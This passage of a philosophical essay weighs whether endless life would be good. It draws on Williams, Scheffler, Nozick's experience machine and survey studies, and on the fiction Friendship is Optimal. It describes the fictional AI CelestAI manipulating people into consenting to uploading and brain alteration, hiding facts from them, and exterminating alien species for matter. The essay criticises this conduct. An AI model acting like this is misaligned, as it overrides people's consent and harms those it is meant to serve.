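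These studies are suggestive, but they only find correlations among people who have lived for less than a century, so we can't infer from them what ten thousand years would do to someone with an easily satisfied temperament. Tanyi and Karlander add that the psychology of boredom is irrelevant, because for Williams boredom is only a symptom. The problem is that the immortal has nothing left to achieve, and this would be a problem even if she felt cheerful about it. They compare her to Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll the same rock uphill for ever, though they admit that some philosophers think even Sisyphus could have a meaningful life.

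Bortolotti and Nagasawa seem to have found a gap in the simplest version of the argument, which infers despair directly from repetition. Gorman's version avoids this gap because it depends little on repetition. Gorman's immortal loses interest in life because she runs out of things she is able to care about.

### Changing a little at a time

Other critics dispute premise 5. Few people at seventy want what they wanted at seven, but hardly anyone concludes that the child had no reason to grow up. Aaron Smuts suggests that an immortal's categorical desires could likewise overlap, with new ones arriving as old ones fade, so that she would never run out of them or suddenly become a different person.

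People seem to find some kinds of change more threatening than others. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine meeting someone they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of 25. Respondents were most likely to call the acquaintance a different person if his moral traits had changed, for instance if he no longer cared about other people's suffering. Changes in memory, personality or preferences mattered less. This suggests that an immortal could replace most of her hobbies and ambitions and still seem like the same person, provided that she stayed kind, although evidence about how people judge identity doesn't show what they have reason to want.

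Tanyi and Karlander answer Smuts on Williams's behalf. They distinguish choosing immortality once from choosing, at regular intervals, to live a bit longer. Someone who chooses once has to judge all of eternity by what she cares about today, and desires she will reach only after a million small changes may mean nothing to her. Someone who chooses again every century only has to want the next century. Tanyi and Karlander think even she will run into trouble, because Williams held that we cannot change some parts of our character. But they concede that nobody has shown how rigid those parts are.

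If they aren't very rigid, premise 5 fails for the woman who keeps renewing. She may have no reason now to want to be alive in the year 12,000, but she doesn't have to decide about that yet.

### Two lists of projects

Mara, an imaginary immortal, has a fixed list of six projects that make her want to live: raising a family (25 years), learning ten languages (40), writing five novels (25), mapping the plants of a large island (60), mastering the cello (30) and studying mathematics (120). If she does them one at a time, she will finish in 300 years. Even a list a thousand times as long would run out after 300,000 years, and she would still have an endless life ahead of her.

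This version of Mara tests premise 4. Williams's argument requires that she have nothing to live for once she finishes her list, while Fischer would point out that she can now play the cello. Premise 3 is true of her only because we gave her a fixed list, and we haven't yet asked whether real people have one.

So suppose finished projects can lead to new ones. After mapping the plants, Mara wonders how they reached the island. Her projects last 50 years on average, and we can assume the new ones do too. If each finished project has an even chance of leading to one more, she can expect about 600 years of projects in total before she runs out. If the chance is nine in ten, she can expect about 3,000 years, but she still eventually runs out.

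Mara may never run out of projects if each finished project leads to more than one new project on average. Suppose each has a 60% chance of leading to two more and a 40% chance of leading to none. Let *q* be the probability that the line of projects descending from a single project eventually dies out. Then *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², and the relevant solution is *q* = 2/3. Mara starts with six projects, so the probability that all six lines die out is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, which leaves her about a 91% chance of never running out.

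This version tests premise 3. Mara escapes boredom only if the odds stay good for ever. If Gorman is right that each person can care about only a finite number of things, the odds must eventually worsen, however curious she is at the start. Nobody knows whether Gorman's claim is true of human beings, and experiments on people with ordinary lifespans can't settle it. Mikel Burley, in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), argues that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and doubts whether the question is coherent.

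The growing list also tests premise 5. After forty rounds of new projects, Mara may no longer care about anything on her first list. She might reasonably wonder what all forty rounds had to do with her if she had to choose them at the outset. But if she can choose again after each project, she will always have a next one she already wants to start.

### Does valuing anything require a deadline?

Samuel Scheffler raises a different objection to immortality in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He thinks that if we were immortal, we might never have come to value the things we do, which is different from claiming that we would use them up. We care about some things more than others partly because our time is short and we can't do everything. Our ideas of health, safety and risk also make sense only for creatures who can come to harm. An immortal would have little need to set priorities and little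 to fear, so it isn't clear that she would have values like ours. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, Scheffler thinks that Williams's arguments aren't really about immortality and would apply much more widely if they worked.

If Scheffler is right, the trouble doesn't take centuries to begin. The philosopher Todd May gives an example from his own life. He would have liked to be a novelist as well, but had to choose. With endless time he could have been both, which would have spared him a painful kind of regret. But May thinks friendships and family ties would also become less serious, because there would always be time for another friend.

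Even with unlimited time, other things can be scarce. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that a father who wants to see his daughter's first steps has to be there when she takes them, even if both of them will live forever. Someone in agony isn't comforted by having plenty of time to feel better. And an immortal who always puts off her novel until next year will never write it, so she still has a reason to start at some point. In Prime Intellect's world, pain is optional and nothing has to decay, so there are fewer deadlines. But other people can still say no, and someone who loves you now may not wait a century for you.

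Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also reply that the immortality we could realistically hope for wouldn't be endless. Someone who never aged or fell ill could still die by driving off a cliff. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average. This is a good reply for medical immortality, but it doesn't apply to residents of Cyberspace, who can't die by any means.

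Scheffler is probably right that people with endless time would value things differently, but it doesn't follow that they would value nothing, or that their values would be worse than ours. An argument about how mortals set priorities isn't enough to show that people born in Cyberspace, who have never had limited time, can't love anyone.

### If people may leave

Elina can stop taking the elixir, and she does when she has had enough. Williams himself says we may be lucky in having "the chance to die". His argument is therefore much stronger against a world where death is forbidden than against one where it is optional.

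If he is right about everyone, then where death is forbidden, each resident gets a finite stretch of good life followed by endless boredom, which is horrifying. If he is right about only one person in a million, then fourteen million of Cyberspace's fourteen trillion residents will end up as bored as Elina and unable to die. Doing that to them would be terrible even if everyone else were happy.

If death is optional, the argument can show at most that everyone will eventually choose to die, perhaps after 600 years, perhaps after 600,000. That doesn't seem worse than dying at eighty. Gorman's warning about betting is also much weaker in this case, because people who can choose to die when they stop enjoying life don't have to bet on being able to enjoy eternity.

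If people had the option to die, a sensible AI would make them wait and ask again, because a person can easily mistake a bad decade for permanent boredom, and death is the one choice they can't undo. The AI would also have to avoid altering people's minds to keep them from asking.

Optional death does much less to answer Scheffler, because someone who can die whenever she likes, but never has to, still has as much time as she wants. In the master's thesis *Death and Value Reignition*, Anderson (2014) argues that people can recover from Elina's kind of boredom in any finite life, because a sense that time is running out revives their desires. Anderson thinks nothing can revive them where death is impossible. Anderson counts an uploaded person as mortal, since something could always destroy the computer. But a resident who trusts the AI to keep her safe won't feel that time is running out.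 If Anderson is right about how desires revive, she might have to set a date for her death and ask the AI to enforce it in order to recover from boredom.

Some recent enthusiasts of immortality see no need for a deadline. In the online essay *Immortality is Awesome, Actually*, jdjayne argues that meaning comes from taking part in an unfinished world, so an immortal can live meaningfully as long as new things keep happening. This assumes that the immortal will go on caring about the new things, which Williams denies. But jdjayne also discusses a capsule from the video game *Mother 3* that keeps its occupant alive and perfectly safe for ever and that nobody can reopen. Hardly anyone would choose to get in. The better capsule that jdjayne designs for immortals has room for company and a door that opens from the inside.

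## Life in CelestAI's shards

A shard in *Friendship is Optimal* is rather like jdjayne's better capsule. It keeps people safe, has room for company, and offers a way out, though only through death. TV Tropes notes that CelestAI lets some residents die if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Residents can't go home, because uploading destroys their bodies and CelestAI eventually destroys their home too.

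Most people have little reason to leave. Residents are always healthy, and one who "dies" in an accident wakes up in hospital after a bit of pain. CelestAI has abolished the bodily functions that people find tedious and kept the ones they enjoy, such as eating and sex. Ponies don't eat meat, so CelestAI grows plants that taste like it. Pregnancy happens only to those who want it, takes three months and doesn't hurt. The scenery needn't obey ordinary geometry, so a flat high above the street can be a few steps up from the pavement. CelestAI also keeps a copy of all human art, so residents can still listen to Bach.

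Who else lives in a shard depends on the resident. Chatoyance describes several kinds of shard in *Her First Breath*, the tenth chapter of *Caelum Est Conterrens* ("Heaven Is Terrifying"), a companion story set in Iceman's world. Some shards form around one uploaded person who has no interest in other humans. Others hold families or groups of friends who wanted to stay together. A few are whole cities of uploaded people, but in the most common kind, uploaded people live among created minds.

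### Light Sparks and Hoppy Times

David is one of Iceman's contented residents. Before uploading, he is lonely and has no luck with dating, and CelestAI uses this to win him over. While playing the game, he meets a shy unicorn called Butterscotch, stands up for her against a bully, and falls in love with her. At that stage she is only a character CelestAI operates. When David uploads and becomes Light Sparks, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own. She keeps most of her history, although CelestAI edits out the constant bullying.

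CelestAI doesn't make everything easy for Light Sparks. Uploaded people can walk and gallop immediately, but he doesn't know how to use his horn and has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning things that way. CelestAI rewards residents for almost everything they do with points called bits and, if they like them, badges. The rewards are useful only for bragging, but they also steer the behavior of people who enjoy watching a number go up. Light Sparks notices that an epiphany has earned him four times as many bits as a particularly good round of sex, and he wonders whether it made him four times as happy.

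He also keeps a human friend, James, whom he knew before uploading. James runs a coffee shop that sometimes connects to his shard.

Lars has a much worse start. He thinks ponies are for girls, and he goes along with the commercial deal behind uploading because it will make him rich. As more people leave for Equestria, there is less to spend the money on. He eventually agrees to upload while drunk, and his first month as Hoppy Times is miserable. Then he learns that CelestAI could have changed him to enjoy being a pony. He knows he would have refused if it had offered this at the beginning, so he demands to know why it didn't arrange for him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realizes that it did.

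CelestAI alters his brain at his request. From then on he spends most of his time drinking and having sex, in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion.

CelestAI may have served Hoppy Times's existing values, as with Light Sparks, rather than replaced them. Lars, who became Hoppy Times, asks what good his money is if he doesn't get to spend it making himself happy. If he wanted the money for happiness, he now has what he wanted, and the change removed an obstacle to his goal without giving him a new one. It may have been a poor goal, but he had it before CelestAI altered his brain.

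### The case for paradise

A defender of the shards might begin with Rachel, a girl who runs away from her abusive mother to an uploading centre and becomes a pegasus filly named Almond Tart. Many of the first people to upload are dying. It is hard to wish that any of them had not uploaded, but a shard could be a wonderful refuge and still not be a utopia, so the defender also needs to say what is good about life there for people who weren't in trouble.

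Residents don't need to know what to wish for. In Cyberspace, a bored person has to work out that a harder life would suit them and then ask for it. CelestAI knows people's minds well enough to give them difficulties without being asked, as it does with Light Sparks and his magic. This answers much of Roger Williams's worry that people with unlimited power will get what they ask for and find it dull. CelestAI could probably have helped Caroline too, though she would have had to live as a pony. It lets some people die, so it might even have given her a life with a real risk of death if it were convinced that she valued one.

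Residents can also have much of what objective list theorists count as good for a person. They can learn, and if ordinary intelligence or memory holds them back, CelestAI will increase it. They can raise families. Chatoyance's CelestAI promises a newly uploaded woman that any foals she has will be complete new beings, and that she may one day have grandchildren. Residents' friends don't grow old and die, as Elina Makropulos's did. In Chatoyance's shards, created minds are equal in every respect to uploaded ones, so friends who were created are people too.

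The original My Little Pony television series would give an AI a better model of a good life than most advertising would. Gwern Branwen's *MLP* calls the show's world a utopia that people would want to live in, because its characters get better at things. One opens several shops, and another copes with her social anxiety and eventually founds an animal refuge. Gwern quotes Samuel Johnson's view that life offers no higher pleasure than overcoming difficulties and then finding new ones.

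CelestAI does its best to reduce mental suffering, but residents can still experience some. A hedonist might count the remaining suffering as a defect, while someone who thinks grief is part of loving people would be relieved that it is still possible.

The best case for the shards depends on CelestAI actually knowing what each person values and providing it, which Iceman can stipulate. It doesn't require that pleasure is all that matters.

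### Through friendship and ponies

Oddly, everyone in the shards has to live as a pony. This is because Hanna built CelestAI to run a toy company's game, not because anyone decided it would be best for humanity. TV Tropes points out that she was rich enough to have built whatever AI she thought the world needed.

How much residents lose depends on what they value. A pony can love someone or study mathematics about as well as a human can, but a pianist who loves the feel of the keys under her fingers would lose more. CelestAI could find her a substitute, as it does for people who miss meat, or change her with her agreement so that she no longer minds. It seems to prefer leaving minds alone where it can, since it departs from the television series in places so that people will need fewer changes. But some values allow no compromise, and a person who wants there to be human beings in a thousand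 years will not get that in any shard.

Having to live as a pony probably isn't enough to make life in a shard bad for most people, but it is a much better reason to doubt that the shards are the best possible future. One theme, chosen by a toy company, constrains every life in the universe for as long as the universe lasts. Someone who would happily spend a century as a pony might still think it a ridiculous waste to limit every life this way.

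Changes to residents' minds are more serious, but they vary greatly. Chatoyance's heroine lost half her sense of smell in a childhood bicycle crash. CelestAI restores it, and her first meals as a pony are the most intense experiences of her life. She would surely have agreed to this beforehand. Hoppy Times wouldn't have agreed beforehand to be made to enjoy being a pony, and he says so. He asked for the change only after a month of misery that CelestAI foresaw and could have prevented.

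CelestAI can change someone only if they want the change at a fundamental level and say so, aloud or in writing. That would be a good safeguard if residents could leave. Lars could then have treated his first month as a trial, decided that he hated being a pony and gone home. But uploading has left him no home to return to, so he can only be altered or stay miserable. Unsurprisingly, he prefers to be altered, and CelestAI doesn't need to force him to agree.

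If Hoppy Times now enjoys his life and wants it to go on, hedonists and most desire theorists will say that it is going well for him. I suspect many readers pity him anyway, partly because he spends eternity drunk. But many people on Earth whose brains haven't been altered also spend most of their weekends drinking.

### After the first hundred million years

Iceman's story spans hundreds of millions of years, and most residents show no sign of boredom. This is Iceman's assumption, so it is not evidence against Bernard Williams's argument that an endless life would become tedious. CelestAI can also remove a person's capacity for boredom if they agree. Williams would say that residents who agreed may be in Elina's position and unable to notice.

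The others face a version of Williams's dilemma. A resident who keeps an ordinary human memory can remember only a small part of so long a life. If she remembers the last thousand years, then after a hundred million years she has forgotten 99.999% of her past. She may enjoy a story, friend or puzzle for the thousandth time and think it is new. This needn't be unpleasant, since people who have forgotten a good detective novel are often pleased to read it again. But it would bother someone who wanted to keep building on her past, because she would have forgotten nearly all of it.

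A resident could instead keep asking for a larger memory and a better mind, and so never need to repeat anything. Some of Iceman's characters do have their abilities greatly increased, and by the end nobody with an unmodified mind can comprehend how large Equestria has become. After enough improvements, though, the resident may have about as little in common with the person who uploaded as that person had with an infant. Few of us regret growing up, so this may be fine, especially if she can stop at any point and decide whether to continue. It would appeal less to someone who uploaded because she wanted *her* life to continue, with the same marriage and the same sense of humour.

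Neither path is obviously a horror. CelestAI can also match the path to the person, which is an advantage over any single plan for immortality. But residents who never stop growing will need more and more matter to run on, so they benefit when CelestAI consumes other people's planets.

### Does anyone arrive?

So far we have assumed that people survive uploading. According to an entry on TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page where fans collect disturbing implications of the story, every uploaded person is dead and has been replaced in Equestria by a digital copy that doesn't realize it is a copy. On this view, CelestAI has probably adjusted the copy so that it won't think too deeply about the matter.

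*Caelum Est Conterrens* is the most sympathetic reply, partly because Chatoyance doesn't hide the unpleasant details. Síofra Aisling is forty-six, lives in Berlin, and hates her job. After much agonizing, she agrees to upload. Over ten hours, tiny machines enter her skull, follow the branches of her nerve cells, and record every connection. CelestAI then freezes what is left of her, shatters it into powder, and sells the organic part as compost.

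It also discards most of the recorded pattern as common to all humans, and runs what is unique to her on a standard, improved version of the human brain. It repairs the damage from small strokes and old knocks on the head, then wakes her as Lavender Rhapsody, a pony. She has lunch and dinner, gets her first kiss from a stallion she already knew from the game, and goes to bed happy.

In bed she asks CelestAI whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks what her name used to be and whether she remembers her life. She does. CelestAI tells her she has answered her own question, and she feels ashamed of having made such a fuss.

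This counts against the suggestion that CelestAI stops people from wondering, since Lavender wonders on her first night. But CelestAI answers her with a bad argument. Suppose the machines had recorded Síofra's brain without damaging it. She would get up from the chair, go home and dread work in the morning, while Lavender woke up in a castle. Both would remember Síofra's life, so both would pass the test. Yet the woman in Berlin wouldn't think she had escaped her job, and she would object if somebody proposed to kill her on the grounds that Lavender was doing well.

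Losing the discarded pattern is less worrying if Chatoyance's narrator is right that it was the same in everyone, just as you wouldn't lose yourself by swapping your heart for an identical one. The improvements are harder to assess, because CelestAI's standard brain leaves out what the narrator calls flaws and extravagances, and a person's character might depend on some of those.

Some fan writers avoid the problem by having CelestAI transfer the brain one neuron at a time while the person stays conscious, so there is never a moment when one mind stops and another starts. Fans at TV Tropes also point out that we lose consciousness whenever we sleep, and nobody thinks we die every night. Sleep is a loose comparison, because the same brain wakes up. Gradual transfer is more reassuring, but it isn't what happens to Síofra.

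Another reply is that Lavender may not be the same person, but that this doesn't matter much. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, and that a perfect copy preserves these about as well as an ordinary night's sleep does. On that view, Síofra gets nearly everything she could reasonably want.

People who can't settle whether they would survive uploading still have to decide whether to do it. Say Síofra has forty years left on Earth and could expect at least 10,000 years in a shard. If she cares only about how many years she gets, uploading is the better bet as long as her chance of surviving it is above 0.4%. For someone with a month to live, the required chance is far smaller. Most of us care about more than the number of years, and a parent of small children might reasonably refuse at much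 better odds. But the calculation shows why even quite firm sceptics might be tempted.

If the sceptics are right, the victims are the people who lay down in the chair, and Lavender is a new person with a good life and another woman's memories. Uploading could then be the largest mass killing in history, but that wouldn't make the shards a bad place to live.

### Minds made to suit someone else

Created minds live in the shards too. Chatoyance puts the total number of minds in Equestria at over a hundred billion while some people are still on Earth. Even if all of humanity had uploaded, created minds would outnumber human ones by more than ten to one. The chapter also gives a much smaller total for human-level minds, about a hundred million, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But if created minds are conscious and far outnumber everyone else, whether Equestria is a utopia depends mostly on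 how good their lives are.

The ponies CelestAI creates for its shards seem to be happy. CelestAI designs them to be content, and Iceman has said that it values them as much as it values humans. In Chatoyance's version, they fulfil other people's values and have their own fulfilled in return. They would never have existed otherwise. Parents often have children partly because they want a family or someone to take over the farm, and we don't usually think that this wrongs the children.

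But parents can't choose what their child will want, and a farmer's child can grow up to hate farming. CelestAI chooses a created mind's desires to fit an uploaded person's values, so all the adjustment is made to the created mind. A resident can have any pony in the shard as a partner, or as little more than a bed warmer, and the pony will agree because CelestAI made a pony who would. Agreement is normally evidence that an arrangement suits the person who agrees, but here it is mainly evidence that CelestAI can design minds that will agree.

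A shard is much worse if its resident is cruel, because CelestAI satisfies values without judging them. Iceman points out that it could satisfy a serial killer by designing perfect victims, some of whom would enjoy what happened to them. A strict hedonist may not object to the treatment of victims who enjoy it, though almost everyone else will. "Some" also allows for victims who don't enjoy it, and for them Equestria would be hell by any standard.

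A 2016 post on Eldraeverse, the blog for a science fiction setting with its own godlike AI, says the really horrifying part of the story is that CelestAI makes people to satisfy other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical. The AI in the writer's own setting would happily satisfy your values through friendship and ponies, but with stricter rules on consent and some ethical limits.

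I think that lesson is right about the killers, since an AI could refuse to make victims and still run shards for everyone else. I'm less sure that any check on residents' values would answer the worry about minds whose desires exist to suit another person. Butterscotch, for example, had no say in whom she would love, even though her partner is kind to her.

### Everyone outside

CelestAI may not upload people without their consent, but it mistreats those who stay on Earth. It never stops asking them to upload, and it accepts a "yes" shouted in anger as consent. It lets one man die when it could have given him medical help. The others watch civilization collapse. After the last human dies, CelestAI takes the Earth apart, which kills every remaining plant and animal.

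CelestAI offers to upload aliens only if their brains are similar enough to human ones. The one species that passes this test has six limbs, and CelestAI persuades its members to upload. It breaks down the other species for raw material, however intelligent they are, and by the end it intends to harvest all the matter in the universe.

CelestAI could have uploaded the aliens too, and they would have taken up a tiny part of the hardware it made from their galaxy. It kills them because Hanna's definition leaves them out. Someone who simply adds up well-being might argue that a galaxy full of shards contains far more happiness than the few inhabited planets it replaced, but this doesn't explain why the aliens had to die. Nor did residents need the extra matter, since CelestAI could already run Equestria adequately while its probes were on their way. The matter lets shards run faster and residents'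 minds grow, which is a poor justification for exterminating a civilization.

Life in a shard is just as pleasant despite this. Residents may not know about it, because CelestAI could hide it from anyone who would be upset. But it makes the future as a whole a catastrophe, unless the aliens count for almost nothing. Even someone who finds the shards delightful should want a CelestAI with a better definition of "human".

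### How readers take it

There is little evidence about what readers think. In the best-known remark, Gwern says in *MLP* that readers are split almost evenly over whether the story is a utopia or a dystopia, but he doesn't cite a poll or a count. Gwern knows the community well, so the remark may well be accurate, but it is an impression of the people who chose to talk about the story online, and they may not be typical even of its readers.

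In a discussion of *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, a post on LessWrong, one commenter says they saw the story as a utopia because much of what is valuable in the world survives and lots of people seem satisfied. The commenter would choose that world over today's, but adds that this doesn't make it the best possible world, and recommends dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" altogether. Gwern's typical reader would make the same choice, despite calling the shards hell.

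The Eldraeverse post expresses horror at the made-to-order minds, but also says humanity got absurdly lucky compared with most people who meddle with building a superintelligence.

Other fans think that admirers have misread the story. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for matters of opinion, says that some people needed an explanation that the story is cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. Iceman did want to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but that doesn't determine whether life in a shard would be good. The admirers may have understood that CelestAI destroys galaxies and been thinking only about the residents when they said they would like to go.

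One writer on AI risk makes a stronger claim, that the story is nominally horror but mainly makes readers want to live in pony heaven, or in something like Prime Intellect's world. This fits the complaint about misreading, and it is plausible because the story spends so much time with people who are getting what they want. Testing it would require asking readers what they want both before and after they read the story.

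The comments on the early chapters of *Caelum Est Conterrens* are at least spontaneous. Many readers are just pleased that Chatoyance is writing again, but the comments often mix delight with unease. One reader is frightened and doesn't know why. Another wants one of the fictional devices used to play the game, despite not knowing what chaos will follow. Two readers argue about a scene in which the game pronounces Síofra's name correctly without any hint of how to say it. One finds this disturbing, while the other asks whether games aren't supposed to work that way.

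These readers hadn't yet reached Síofra's life in Equestria, so their comments are better evidence of how people react to CelestAI than of how they judge the shards. They were also fans, reading a favourite author on a site for pony fiction. The editors of a wiki page about disturbing implications have the opposite bias, since the page exists to list such implications. We can conclude that intelligent readers disagree, and that some hold both views at once, but not what proportion of people in general would upload.

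In 2023 Iceman withdrew the story as a forecast, arguing that the language models behind modern chatbots work nothing like CelestAI. They learn human values from text rather than pursuing a single built-in goal, as Yudkowsky's theories had predicted they would. The writer who thinks the story makes people want its heaven considers this retraction premature but takes similar ideas seriously. Their dispute is about whether anyone is likely to build a CelestAI, and someone who agreed with Iceman about that could still be unsure whether to say yes to one.

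## The experience machine and contact with reality

Someone might expect to survive uploading and be happy afterwards, but still turn CelestAI down because life in a shard isn't real. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this objection its best-known form in *The Experience Machine* (1974), a thought experiment in which scientists can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, and when they run out you spend a few minutes or hours outside the tank choosing the next two years. Inside, you don't know you are in a machine. Anyone else who wants a tank can have one, so you needn't stay out to look after people. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

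Nozick expects you to refuse the experience machine and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and not merely feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made up, where we can't make contact with anything deeper.

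Nozick concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If he is right, hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which only a person's mental states are good or bad for them. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) separates the argument into two steps. The first is that most reasonable people say they would refuse the machine. The second is that their refusal is best explained by reality mattering to them for its own sake. A critic can deny that people would refuse, or accept that they would and explain it differently.

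In 1989 Nozick returned to the machine with a version that you enter for life and forget having entered. He also narrowed the question to whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for the best, rather than just better than a life of torture. He compared it to the life of a man who takes pride in his work and family and never finds out that his admirers laugh at him and his children detest him. Few of us would want our own children to live like that.

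### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick also imagines machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be, as long as you are still you. This answers his second reason, but he thinks nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. A *result machine* produces any result in the world that you would have produced yourself, so you can make a difference without doing the work. Nozick still objects that these machines live our lives for us. Perhaps, he says, we want to live our own lives in contact with reality, though he doesn't work out what that involves.

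Prime Intellect and CelestAI resemble Nozick's transformation and result machines more than his experience machine. Both will transform people, and Prime Intellect produces almost any result a resident asks for. In one way it goes further than the result machine, which produces only what you would have produced yourself. Prime Intellect gives private planets to people who could not have made them.

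### Would people leave the machine?

For decades, many philosophers treated Nozick's argument as a decisive objection to hedonism. Then Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in an experiment published in 2010. In his version, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), you learn that you are already in an experience machine because somebody connected you by mistake. You can return to your real life or stay, in which case the staff will erase your memory of the conversation.

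If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most of them should also want to leave the machine if they learned they were already in it. De Brigard put several versions of this scenario to students, with about 24 in each group. When real life meant a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% still chose to stay. When De Brigard said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

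De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. He argues that we refuse Nozick's machine because we start outside it, while his students wanted to stay because they had imagined starting inside. De Brigard still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people who spend their time in virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

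The samples were small. If 12 of 24 people choose to stay, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't put Nozick's own scenario to the same students. And as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Still, if reality mattered far more to people than anything else, we would expect more of them to choose Monaco.

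Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality. Another 77 read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now pick one for good. About 55% of these students said the machine would be best for him.

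Weijers made several changes at once, and support for the machine rose from 16% to 55%. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) looked back on two rounds of the study and attributed about 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past evenly. But choosing for a stranger may do more than remove bias. We don't know what Boris, the stranger, cares about, so it is natural to fall back on what he would enjoy.

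A 55% majority among 77 people is too small to distinguish from an even split, and Weijers concludes that the fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. This counts against the view that Nozick had settled the matter.

### Is it a bias to want to keep your friends?

The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have had a good reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would mean losing everyone they knew and starting again somewhere strange. Choosing to keep the people you love over a slightly more enjoyable life without them isn't status quo bias. Smith surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in a machine when leaving meant starting afresh.

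Weijers explored this in two larger surveys of American adults. In one, 140 people considered a machine that would serve them alone, giving them vastly more enjoyable experiences and imitations of their favourite people. 42% thought that accepting was best for them, even though they would never meet a real person again. In the other survey, 101 people read the same offer but also learned that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were out of reach for ever. Of this group, 68% would accept.

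Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, infers that people matter to us more than reality does. The result suggests that much of what people want from reality is the people in it. But the second group had to choose between an imitation of their families and no family at all, so their answers don't show how many people would prefer an imitation to the real thing.

Something similar happens in *Friendship is Optimal*. Each person who uploads leaves Earth lonelier for those who remain, which makes them more likely to upload too. The last person to upload might have preferred that nobody had gone. Nearly everyone accepts CelestAI's offer, but this doesn't show that nearly everyone prefers Equestria to the Earth they started with. CelestAI's offer is still kinder than Weijers's, because families can share a shard.

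### How much is reality worth?

Rowland thinks Weijers's results are compatible with rejecting hedonism. In Weijers's story, Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could care about reality and still think he should give it up for that much more pleasure. To find out whether people give reality any weight at all, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

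The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Another objection is the *freebie problem*. Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If both lives contain the same pleasure, you should still choose the real one, because there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something and you lose no pleasure by choosing it. So even a fairly confident hedonist could give the answer that Rowland counts against hedonism.

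Rowland did ask people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. This is decent evidence that most people value reality, but it doesn't show that they value it much. Rowland's result and Weijers's are consistent if reality is one good among several and many people would trade it for a large enough gain in happiness. This is enough for Nozick's conclusion, because he claimed only that *something* besides experience matters, but it doesn't show that a world without much reality must be bad.

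Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, while 53% would take an experience pill. Some of the difference may be because pills are more familiar than experience machines. But the pill changes how you feel without changing what you perceive, so you would still see your actual friends. The result therefore fits Nozick's view that people dislike losing touch with the world. Nearly half refused even the pill, perhaps because, as Nozick says, we want our emotions to fit the facts.

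Philosophers are about as reluctant as Weijers's students. In a 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would. Their training may not make these answers more reliable. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr found evidence that philosophers are not immune to the usual biases. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had rejected part of the story or added to it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

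### What residents lose and keep

Hardly anyone in either story lives in anything like Nozick's tank. The table compares his 1974 machine with ordinary life in the two worlds.

| | Nozick's machine | Cyberspace | A shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world | Continues outside the tank | Prime Intellect has turned it into data | CelestAI is using it up to make hardware |
| Other humans | None inside | All of them, if they agree to meet | Family, friends, strangers or nobody |
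| The truth about one's situation | The user doesn't know it | Residents know it, and can ask for more | Residents know the outline, but CelestAI can hide the rest |
| Real minds for company | None | Fourteen trillion people | Created minds, and any humans who share the shard |
| Effects of one's choices | None on anyone inside | Real, but limited by other people's consent | Real for everyone in the shard |

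Wireheads in Roger Williams's novel have given up almost everything in the table, and all three of Nozick's reasons apply to them. Few people seem to want that for everyone. K. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that participants may have imagined it as boring or disgusting, though it would be neither for the people inside. Asking about everyone may also have made them think about morality, but whether a granted-wish future is a utopia is a question about everyone too.

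### Do Nozick's reasons still apply?

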